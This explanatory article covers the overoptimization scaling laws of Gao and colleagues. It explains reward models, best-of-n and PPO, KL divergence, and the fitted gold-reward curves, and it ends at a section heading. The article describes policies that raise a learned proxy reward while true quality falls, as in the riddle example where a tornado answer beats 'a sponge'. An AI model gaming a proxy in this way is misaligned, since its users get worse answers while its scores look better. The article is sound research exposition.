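# Fitted formulas for gold reward under best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

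## Proxy reward, gold reward and two ways of optimizing

Language models first learn to continue text. Developers then train them to give answers that suit their users, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would pick. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in September 2026, treats RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks with checkable results. RLHF is the main method for the part that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

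A reward model only approximates people's judgement, so optimizing a language model too hard for high scores can make its answers worse by that judgement. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tried to quantify the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They plotted the quality of the answers against how far optimization had moved the language model from its starting point, and fitted a short formula to the curve for each of two common ways of optimizing.

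### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers usually build it from a language model by removing the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into predictions of the next word, and adding a layer that outputs a single score. The training data are comparisons: a prompt x, a response y₁ that a labeller preferred, and a response y₂ that the labeller rejected. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

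P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) over all comparisons, so the penalty is largest when the rejected response scored well above the preferred one. The loss depends only on score differences, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, and researchers have to fix the zero point by convention.

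Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They explained that these models are imperfect because they have limited capacity and are trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries. Some of the errors were biased toward longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Optimizing against that score would tend to produce longer summaries whether or not the length helps.

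The labels are also noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained by RLHF to follow instructions. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted labellers' choices with 72% accuracy for those who had supplied training data and 70% for others. These figures are respectable for ordinary answers, but optimization favours the highest-scoring answers, including those whose scores are too high by mistake.

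Proxy reward is the score that developers optimize, which comes from a learned reward model. Gold reward is the score that represents the true objective. In ordinary RLHF, the true objective is human judgement, and nobody has human scores for every response.

### Best-of-n and PPO

In this literature, a language model is a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. The initial policy is the model before any optimization against the reward model.

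Best-of-n is the simpler way to optimize. The initial policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest proxy reward. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used n of 4, 16 and 64 for a question-answering system. The method needs no additional training, so the language model's weights never change, but each answer takes more computation. Best-of-n still defines a new policy, because responses with high proxy reward come out more often. It can only return responses that the initial policy wrote, so it is unlikely to return one that the initial policy almost never produces unless n is very large.

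Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The usual algorithm in this work is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. One round of it goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. The algorithm updates the weights so that responses that scored better than expected become more probable and those that scored worse become less so.

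The updates can easily be too large, so PPO clips the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Moving the probability past this range in the rewarded direction brings no further gain in that round. On a set of simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit.

Clipping restrains each round relative to the policy just before it. Over many rounds the policy can still travel a long way from where it began. For this reason Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward, so that PPO maximized

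r(x, y) − λ log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the initial policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Most papers write β for λ. That letter has another job here, as a coefficient of the fitted curves.) The penalty keeps responses closer to the kind that the reward model saw in training, and it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs. Gao and colleagues set λ to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs except those that tested the penalty itself.

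Both methods can produce answers that people prefer. In the *WebGPT* experiments, people preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time, and they preferred the answers of the version trained with reinforcement learning to the ordinary ones 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggested that best-of-n may have benefited from making many attempts at each question, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of optimizing harder. Isolating that effect requires a measure of how far each method has moved the policy.

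### KL divergence

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the optimized policy from the initial one. Take a response that the optimized policy produces, and divide its probability under the optimized policy by its probability under the initial policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the responses of the optimized policy:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

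with the sum running over all responses y, and the result averaged over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the initial policy produces each half the time. After optimization, the policy produces A 90% of the time and B 10%. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.51 instead. This work always averages over the optimized policy, as in the first calculation.

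Larger values mean the policy has changed more drastically. If the initial policy gave a response to a prompt once in 1,000 attempts and the new policy always gives it, the divergence on that prompt is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. For best-of-n, the divergence can be calculated from n alone. Gao and colleagues wrote their curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. In the two-response example, d is about 0.61.

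### A reward model in place of the labellers

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this rise and fall with human judges. They optimized several policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse even though the reward model predicted that they would improve. Eventually, its scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

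A handful of points can show that a curve bends, but fitting an equation to it takes far more data, because each point must be precise and the differences between neighbouring points are small. When opinion is evenly split, it takes about 2,500 comparisons to estimate the share of people who prefer one policy's answers with a standard error of one percentage point. A curve of twenty such points takes 50,000 comparisons, more than twice the roughly 21,500 that Nakano and colleagues collected for their whole project, and a study of how the curve varies with the reward model needs many curves. Stiennon and colleagues reported that their training set alone had taken thousands of hours of labellers' time.

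So Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the true reward. This gold reward model never changes, and it can score any response in a single run. The rest of the experiment imitates ordinary RLHF.

The initial policies were GPT-3 models that the researchers had fine-tuned for two passes over the human-written InstructGPT demonstrations. The main experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. For each prompt, the policy wrote two responses, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring one was labeled as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 of these comparisons, held out 10% to check the proxies, and used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They excluded two smaller models that predicted the labels hardly better than chance and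 fell off the trend. Finally, they optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or PPO, and used the gold model only to score the resulting responses.

The labelling was deterministic. The response with the higher gold score was always labelled as better, however small the margin, so the labels were consistent, whereas InstructGPT's human labellers disagreed on about a quarter of their comparisons. Gao and colleagues had also tried drawing the labels at random, with probabilities set by the gold scores, and found the results noisier. With deterministic labels, the proxies' errors come from limited size and limited data, not from inconsistent labels, which is one way the setup is easier than real RLHF.

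A more serious limitation is that the gold model is a learned approximation of the preferences of about forty contractors. A policy could raise gold reward and still disappoint people, which would count as a success in the experiment. Gao and colleagues named this gap between the labels and actual human intent as the main limitation of their work. They also warned that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to carry over to human judges. The gold and proxy models share the GPT-3 architecture. If they also share mistakes, a proxy will track the gold model for longer than it would track a person, and gold reward will start to fall later in optimization than human approval would.

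Researchers still use this setup because it makes experiments affordable. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says it lets researchers study overoptimization without expensive human feedback. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) rebuilt it on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

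### The two formulas

A single prompt doesn't show the curve well. Gao and colleagues printed the best-of-n answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", for increasing values of n, using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| n | Response chosen by the proxy | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
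| 30 | A remark about stirring liquids | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Proxy reward can only go up in such a table, since a larger set of candidates contains the smaller one. Gold reward jumps about. The right answer turned up within the first ten attempts, and the proxy then passed it over for a tornado. Averaged over many prompts the jumps cancel and a smooth gold-reward curve appears, which shows mean gold reward as a function of d, counted from its value under the initial policy. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted

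R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Each formula has its own α and β, which depend on factors such as the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. In both, α scales the rise and β scales the term that bends the curve down. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula gives a gain of 0.8 at d = 1 and 1.25 at d = 2.5. The gain falls back to 0.8 at d = 4 and to zero at d = 5. Doubling d doubles the amount subtracted inside the brackets for best-of-n. The reinforcement learning curve turns down more slowly because its formula uses the logarithm of d, so each doubling adds only a fixed β log 2 to the amount subtracted.

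At first, optimization selects responses that are better by both measures, so proxy and gold reward both rise. The gains in gold reward then shrink until it peaks. Past the peak, proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls, and optimization in this region is called overoptimization. Someone who tracks only proxy reward would not see the decline in gold reward.

Gao and colleagues chose these two shapes by trying candidates against their data, without deriving them from a theory of reward models. A curve with two free coefficients can match many curves that rise and then fall gently. The value of the formulas therefore depends on how the researchers measured distance and gold reward, how well the fits hold on data not used to choose the formulas, and whether there is any reason beyond convenience to expect a square root, a quadratic or a logarithm.

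## Measuring how far a policy has moved

The horizontal axis uses the square root of KL divergence because, for small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while mean reward grows in proportion to it.

### Why the axis is a square root

To see this, multiply the initial probability of each response y by 1 + εh(y). The function h sets which responses gain probability and which lose it, and ε sets the size of the change. The new probabilities must still add up to one, so h averages to zero under the initial policy. The KL divergence is the initial policy's average of (1 + εh) log(1 + εh), which for small ε is close to the average of εh + ε²h²/2. The first term averages to zero, which leaves

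KL ≈ (ε²/2) × E₀[h²],

where E₀ is the average over the initial policy's responses. Mean reward changes by ε × E₀[h r]. Doubling ε therefore doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the KL divergence, so the gain is proportional to √KL.

In the earlier example, a prompt has two equally likely responses, A and B. If A is worth one point more than B, raising the probability of A from 50% to 55% gains 0.05 points and gives a KL divergence of 0.0050, so d is 0.071. Raising it to 60% gains 0.10 points and gives a KL divergence of 0.0201, so d is 0.142. The straight line remains fairly accurate for larger changes. At 90%, d is 0.61 and the gain is 0.40, compared with the line's prediction of 0.43.

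Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had already found this pattern experimentally. They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and plotted reward-model score against √KL over the course of training. The curves were close to straight, especially with the largest reward models, and were roughly parallel across policy sizes when the policies were trained and evaluated with the same reward models. They explained the lines by the expansion above, adding that the initial policy had not been optimized for this reward, so there was no reason to expect it to be at a maximum, where the first-order gain would vanish. They concluded that most of RLHF training stays in the range where the small-change approximation holds.

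Their scores came from learned reward models, so the precedent is about proxy reward. Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own proxy scores, which curved at first and then grew roughly linearly with √KL.

At 10 nats, a typical response has become about 22,000 times more probable than it was, which is a large change. But the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token (a word or piece of a word), so 10 nats over 100 tokens is only 0.1 nats per token. In the two-response example, 0.1 nats moves the probability of A from 50% to about 72%. The small-change approximation is therefore plausible for each token, but that doesn't guarantee that reward stays linear when a hundred such shifts combine. There is also a separate theoretical reason for the square root, which appears in a limit on the reward that any policy can gain at a given KL divergence.

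Some training goes well outside this range. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a reinforcement learning system for models that reason at length before answering, drops the KL penalty on the ground that such models can diverge significantly from where they started. Also, d is not strictly a distance, since swapping the two policies changes its value. Bai and colleagues suggested that the straight line might extend further if d were replaced by the geodesic length in Fisher geometry, a path length summed over many tiny steps.

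### The distance of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues took their formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from a footnote by Stiennon and colleagues. To derive it, we give each response a quantile u, the probability that a fresh response from the initial policy has a lower proxy reward. We assume for now that proxy rewards vary continuously, so ties never occur.

1. A single response from the initial policy is equally likely to fall at any quantile between 0 and 1.
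2. The best of n responses has a quantile below t only if all n do, which happens with probability t^n. Differentiating gives the density of the selected response's quantile, n·u^(n−1).
3. Best-of-n selects on score alone, so it multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the selected responses, or log n + (n − 1) × E[log u].
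4. Under the density n·u^(n−1), the average of log u is −1/n.

Putting these together,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Chance of outscoring a fresh response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 66.7% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 99.998% |

The last column is n/(n + 1), because the fresh response and the n candidates are all equally likely to hold the top score.

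OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) offers a rough intuition for the formula. Best-of-n is a little like sampling from the top 1/n of responses, which would give a KL divergence of exactly log n. The actual divergence is up to one nat lower because best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n only at the very top and by less everywhere else. For large n, the selected response comes from below the top 1/n about 37% of the time.

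Distance grows only logarithmically with the number of responses, so going from 5.9 to 10 nats takes sixty times as many responses, and reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion. The formula does not depend on the prompt, the policy or the quality of the proxy. A proxy that gave each response a fixed random score would move the policy as far as an excellent one, but would not raise gold reward on average.

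### When the formula overstates the distance

Real responses are discrete, and a single one can have substantial probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula then gives an upper bound on the KL divergence. A response with probability p covers an interval of quantiles of width p. The multiplier n·u^(n−1) varies across that interval, but the response has a single probability, which is multiplied by the average. Averaging removes part of the difference between the policies, so it can only lower the KL divergence.

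Gao and colleagues, like several other groups, used the formula as an equality. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, showed that the equality holds when each response has a different score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. Later work such as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the formula as an upper bound.

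The formula can greatly overestimate the KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues considered a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the policy soon returns the better output almost every time, so its KL divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 10, the true value is 0.685 nats, but the formula gives 1.40. At n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.91, although the policy has hardly changed since n = 10.

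The same ceiling exists whenever one response has the top score. If the initial policy produces that response with probability p, the true KL divergence cannot exceed log(1/p), however large n becomes. The KL divergence can also approach the ceiling unevenly. In another example from Beirami and colleagues, the three best of 200 possible responses had probabilities of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The KL divergence levelled off, then rose again around n = 1,000 and n = 100,000, as the next better response began to appear among the samples.

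The formula is usually accurate for long answers. Beirami and colleagues showed that its error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. At n = 1,000, the error is therefore below 0.1 nats if no response has a probability above about 1 in 20 million. A 50-token answer in which every token had a 50% chance would be far less likely than that. The formula can be less accurate for short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B on "What is the capital of France?", it was already loose at an n of about 20.

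The error matters most at the right-hand end of a fitted best-of-n curve, where n is largest. Gao and colleagues calculated every best-of-n distance from the formula, so any error places a point too far to the right. Suppose that at n = 1,000, best-of-n already picks the same response to a prompt every time. Raising n to 60,000 then changes neither the policy nor its gold reward on that prompt, but the plotted d still rises from 2.43 to 3.16. Prompts like this stretch the end of the averaged curve, so a decline in gold reward looks gentler than it is and the fitted β tends to be too small.

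Beirami and colleagues described published best-of-n curves as conservative because the policy achieves the same reward at a smaller true distance than the plots show. Past the peak, the correction makes best-of-n look worse, because the loss of gold reward also occurs at a smaller distance. The curve can still predict gold reward from n on similar prompts, because each value of d within best-of-n corresponds to one value of n. However, the discrepancy weakens the interpretation of d as a distance, and therefore any comparison with reinforcement learning.

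Beirami and colleagues proposed a better estimate for when the initial policy's probabilities are available. It uses n and the probability of the response that best-of-n selected. It stays close to the usual formula when n draws would seldom include that response, and levels off when the response is common. In their numerical examples, it closely followed the exact KL divergence.

### Estimating KL divergence during reinforcement learning

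Reinforcement learning has no such formula for the KL divergence, because the policy's new probabilities depend on everything that happened in training. Nobody can compute the divergence directly from its definition either, because the definition sums over every possible string of text. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, describe the usual method, which is to draw responses from the optimized policy, compute the log probability of each under both the optimized and initial policies, and average the differences. Bai and colleagues did this with the responses the policy produced during training.

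The estimate is right on average but noisy. In the two-response example, where optimization took A from 50% to 90%, each sampled A contributes log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and each sampled B contributes log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The true KL divergence is 0.37. With ten samples, the estimate is 0.59 if no B appears and −0.07 if three do. About 7% of ten-sample batches contain three or more Bs and therefore give a negative estimate, even though KL divergence cannot be negative.

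A common remedy, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds the ratio π₀(y)/π(y) minus one to each term. This addition averages to zero over the policy's responses and keeps every term at or above zero. In the example, an A now contributes 0.14 and a B contributes 2.39, and the average is still 0.37. Amini and colleagues found that this estimator can have unbounded variance, because the ratio becomes very large when the new policy has cut a response's probability almost to zero.

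At each position in a sampled response, their own method computes the exact KL divergence between the two policies' predictions for the next token, over the whole vocabulary, and then adds up these divergences. The estimate is still right on average, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple estimate. In tests on GPT-2, which they fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, it gave the most stable estimates of the methods they compared.

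Noise in the KL divergence matters most near the origin of a gold-reward curve, where d, the square root of the divergence, changes fastest. If the true divergence is 0.04 nats, an error of up to 0.02 nats in either direction puts d anywhere from 0.14 to 0.24. Around 25 nats, the same error would make no visible difference, though errors there are often larger.

Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. This is expected if successive updates push the policy in a consistent direction. If they pushed in unrelated directions, the changes would partly cancel, and under the small-change approximation the KL divergence would grow only in proportion to the number of steps. With stronger explicit penalties, the KL divergence levelled off. PPO's clipping also slows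 its growth indirectly.

The number of steps is a poor substitute for d, because a policy with 6 billion parameters reached a smaller KL divergence than one with 1.2 billion in the same number of steps.

### Why d cannot compare the two methods

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve gold reward, and also went further before gold reward declined. Stiennon and colleagues had already noticed the first effect with human judges. When best-of-n and PPO policies had the same average proxy reward, labellers rated their summaries about equally, but the PPO policies were farther from the initial policy. In a post, OpenAI reported that gold reward under reinforcement learning usually began to decline at around 10 nats in tasks such as summarization, and cautioned that "not all nats are equal".

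Gao and colleagues offered an intuition. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, so its KL divergence grows only with log n, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step left behind. This explains how reinforcement learning can travel so far, but not why it gets less reward for the same distance. For that, it helps to split the KL divergence in two:

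KL of responses = KL of scores + average KL among responses with the same score.

The first part measures how much the policy has changed the frequency of each proxy reward. The second measures how much it has changed the relative frequencies of responses with the same proxy reward, a kind of change that cannot raise proxy reward. Under the conditions that make the best-of-n formula exact, the second part is zero for best-of-n. It need not be zero for reinforcement learning. Each update changes weights that affect many responses and is estimated from a limited sample, so the policy can easily change in ways unrelated to the reward.

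Suppose the initial policy uses British spelling in half its responses and American spelling in the rest, and the proxy scores both equally. If training happens to make the policy always use American spelling, the KL divergence rises by log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the reward stays the same. Ten independent changes of this kind would add 6.9 nats, more than the total KL divergence of best-of-1,000 sampling. If a policy needed 4 nats for its gain in reward and irrelevant changes added another 5, it would appear on the plot at d = 3 instead of d = 2.

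Gao and colleagues noted that some changes to a policy raise KL divergence without raising gold or proxy reward, and that some very small, well-aimed changes alter behaviour substantially. They did not measure how much of the KL divergence in their own runs was irrelevant to reward. Changes irrelevant to reward could explain why PPO falls short of the highest reward theoretically possible at a given KL divergence, but the shortfall could have other causes.

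Gold reward can also be plotted against proxy reward, which both methods optimize directly. When Gao and colleagues did this, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike. Early on, reinforcement learning still needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak. Much of the difference in the plots against KL divergence therefore comes from how much KL divergence each method uses to raise proxy reward, and less from how much gold reward accompanies a given proxy reward.

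Gao and colleagues kept d in their formulas because it gave clean trends within each method, but they advised against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. The same caution applies to comparing the fitted coefficients. If gold reward falls more slowly with d under reinforcement learning, the method may only be spreading a similar decline over more KL divergence, so it isn't necessarily safer.

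## The quadratic formula for best-of-n

For best-of-n, the horizontal coordinate of each point is d, which can be calculated from the number of candidates, n. The vertical coordinate is the mean gold reward of the response that the proxy scores highest among n candidates, and researchers have to estimate this mean from a limited supply of responses.

### One pool of responses for every n

Gao and colleagues estimated the average gold reward under best-of-n with a method from Nakano and colleagues that uses the same pool of responses for every n. The pool contains N responses to a prompt, where N is at least as large as the largest n of interest. For each n, the estimate is the average gold reward of the winners across all possible subsets of n responses, where the winner of a subset is the response with the highest proxy reward. This takes fewer responses than running best-of-n many times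 and averaging the winners' gold rewards, since a single run at n = 1,000 uses 1,000 responses to produce one gold reward, for that n only.

The number of subsets is enormous for a realistic pool, but sorting makes it unnecessary to list them. Rank the responses from 1 (lowest proxy reward) to N (highest). The response with rank i wins a subset exactly when the other n − 1 members all rank below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, this happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets. The estimate is therefore

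Σ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × gᵢ, summed from i = n to N,

where gᵢ is the gold reward of the response with rank i.

Suppose a pool has four responses with proxy rewards of −0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 1.2 and gold rewards of −0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, in the same order. The proxy ranks the fourth response above the third, which has the highest gold reward.

| n | Weights, from lowest to highest proxy reward | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
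|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.35 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 1.05 | 0.425 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.20 | 0.30 |

Proxy reward rises throughout, while gold reward rises and then falls. Subtracting the n = 1 value from each entry in the last column gives a small gold-reward curve.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Any n responses from the pool are n independent draws from the initial policy, so every subset is a valid trial of best-of-n. The subsets overlap, but this doesn't bias the average, because the expected value of an average doesn't depend on whether the trials are independent.

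The variance is low because the estimate doesn't depend on an arbitrary grouping of the responses. To estimate best-of-2 from the same four responses, a researcher could instead split them into two pairs and average the two winners. The three possible splits give 0.25, 0.55 and 0.55, so the estimate depends on which split the researcher happens to use. The subset estimator always returns their average, 0.45. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) adapts the same weights to judges whose scores vary from one call to the next, and connects this kind of averaging to a classical result by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. It also points out that responses with tied scores must share their weights equally, because otherwise the result depends on the order in which the responses are stored.

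Whether the estimator has low variance depends on what it is compared with, however. Gao and colleagues compared it with repeatedly drawing n responses with replacement, so that the same response can appear twice in a draw. If those draws come from a fixed pool, their estimator can have the higher variance. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, studied the equivalent problem of estimating the best result from n training runs. In simulations with pools of 30 values, the subset estimator had the highest variance of the three tested, and the gap grew with n. The estimator with replacement was biased downward, because repeated values waste draws, but had the smallest average squared error.

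The variance grows because the weights become concentrated. The response with the highest proxy reward gets a weight of n/N, which is 10% when n is a tenth of the pool and 100% when n is the whole pool. Sampling with replacement gives the top response only about 63% of the weight at n = N, which reduces the variance but makes the estimate behave like one for a smaller n. Dodge and colleagues measured the same score they used for selection, so their result applies directly to proxy reward, but the weights for gold reward are just as concentrated.

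For a curve averaged over many prompts, the unbiased estimator is still the sensible choice. Averaging over more prompts reduces the variance but not the bias, and a bias that grows with n would change the shape of the curve. The curve is still least certain at the largest n. Neighbouring points also share most of their responses, so their errors tend to have the same sign, and the smoothness of the curve is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

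### Peak, height and return to zero

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to these estimates, R(d) = d(α − βd), is a parabola. Completing the square gives

R(d) = α²/(4β) − β(d − α/(2β))².

With α and β both positive, the second term is zero at d = α/(2β) and lowers R everywhere else, so R reaches its maximum of α²/(4β) there. The curve starts from zero with slope α and returns to zero at d = α/β, twice the value of d at the peak. At the peak, the gain in gold reward is half what the straight line αd would give.

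With the invented values used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats, or an n of about 1,400. Gao and colleagues scaled gold reward to have a variance of one, so on their scale the peak would be a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. Gold reward returns to zero at d = 5, which is 25 nats, and best-of-n would need about 200 billion responses per prompt to reach that point.

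The curve is flat near its peak. The fraction of the peak gain lost is the square of the percentage error in d, so a d that is 25% too large or too small loses about 6% of the gain. In the example, best-of-90 and best-of-47,000 both reach a gold reward of 1.17. Stopping at 90 gives up very little gold reward and needs about a sixteenth as many responses as the peak.

The formula predicts the height of the peak more reliably than the n at which it occurs, because n grows exponentially with d². A 10% error in β changes the height by about a tenth but changes the best n by a factor of three or four. In the example, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.18 would raise the height from 1.25 to 1.39 and move the peak from n = 1,400 to about 6,100. Raising β to 0.22 would lower the height to 1.14 and move the peak to about n = 480. If β were 0.1, the peak would be at 25 nats, and no practical best-of-n experiment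 would find any overoptimization.

Multiplying all gold rewards by a constant multiplies α and β by the same constant. This changes the height of the peak but not its location, which depends only on the ratio of α to β. Gao and colleagues plotted the maximum gold rewards that the formula predicts for proxies of different sizes, and their caption gives the maximum as α/(2β), which is the location of the peak. Its height is α²/(4β), and in the example the two differ by a factor of two. The 2023 ICML version of the paper has the same caption. It is unclear from the caption alone whether the plotted values have the same error.

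Beyond d = α/β, the formula predicts answers that are worse than the initial policy's, with losses that keep growing as d increases. If the initial policy's responses have a limited range of gold rewards, the average reward of the selected responses can't fall below the bottom of that range, so the formula can describe only part of the curve. Researchers have to find out by experiment how far it holds.

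### Predicting n = 60,000 from n = 1,000

When Gao and colleagues chose the parabola, their best-of-n curves went up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. In a summary posted online, they said that simple formulas fitted surprisingly well and that they suspected a deeper theoretical reason. A formula found by trial and error can match the data it came from and fail elsewhere, so they ran another experiment with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. They fitted α and β only to the earlier part of each curve and compared the extended parabola with the new results. They describe the test as a true advance prediction because they had chosen the formula before collecting any of the new data, and they reported that the formula predicted gold reward accurately.

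The invented example below shows why such a test is informative. The third column follows the parabola with α = 1 and β = 0.2. The last column follows d(a − b log d), the form Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, with a and b chosen to match the parabola at n = 10 and n = 1,000.

| n | d | Parabola | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
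| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 1.34 |

Up to n = 1,000, the curves in this table differ by at most a few hundredths of a point, and modest noise could hide the difference. At n = 60,000 they are 0.17 apart, and one has started to fall while the other is still rising. A successful prediction in this range is therefore evidence against alternatives that would fit the earlier data about equally well.

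Although n increases sixtyfold in the test, the distance d rises by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. For a weak proxy whose peak comes early, this range lies past the peak and tests how quickly gold reward declines. For a strong proxy, it may contain only the last part of the rise. In both cases, the test gives little evidence about the return to zero or what happens beyond it. Best-of-n is poorly suited to testing that range because, as OpenAI noted, it works only for small amounts of optimization.

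The estimates are also weakest at the largest values of n. If the pool for each prompt contains 60,000 responses, the estimate at n = 60,000 uses the gold reward of only one response per prompt. Gao and colleagues plotted the agreement but did not give a numerical error for the prediction. The new points came from the same experimental setup as the old ones, with the same kind of prompts and the same gold model. The result supports extending a partly measured curve. It doesn't show that a parabola would fit with another gold model or task, although Gao and colleagues mention visually similar results in the question-answering setting of *WebGPT*.

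### Proxy reward follows a different curve

Gao and colleagues also looked for a formula for proxy reward but did not find a satisfactory one. A plot of proxy reward against d looks almost straight, but it is slightly concave because each further unit of distance brings a slightly smaller gain. A line through the origin, αd, therefore fitted poorly.

A small β gives the parabola a gentle bend of this kind, and the fitted values of β were much lower for proxy reward than for gold reward. Still, when Gao and colleagues extended the fits to larger distances, the fits systematically underestimated the proxy reward that best-of-n reached.

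The shape of the data explains both failures. Proxy reward bends early and then grows roughly linearly, whereas a parabola has the same curvature, −2β, everywhere. A parabola fitted to the early data therefore keeps bending where the real curve has nearly straightened, and its predictions are too low. There were also occasional outliers when the reward model or its training set was very small.

This failure makes the result for gold reward somewhat more convincing, because it shows that a parabola doesn't extrapolate well for every quantity that changes smoothly with d. But the test on gold reward is less strict. Best-of-n selects on proxy reward directly, so the proxy curve has less noise, and a small departure from the formula that is visible there might go unnoticed in gold reward.

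Predicting the gap between proxy and gold reward requires a good formula for both. The parabola's prediction of proxy reward is too low at large distances, so using a parabola for both curves would make the predicted gap too small there, even if the gold prediction were exact.

### A curve for the average prompt

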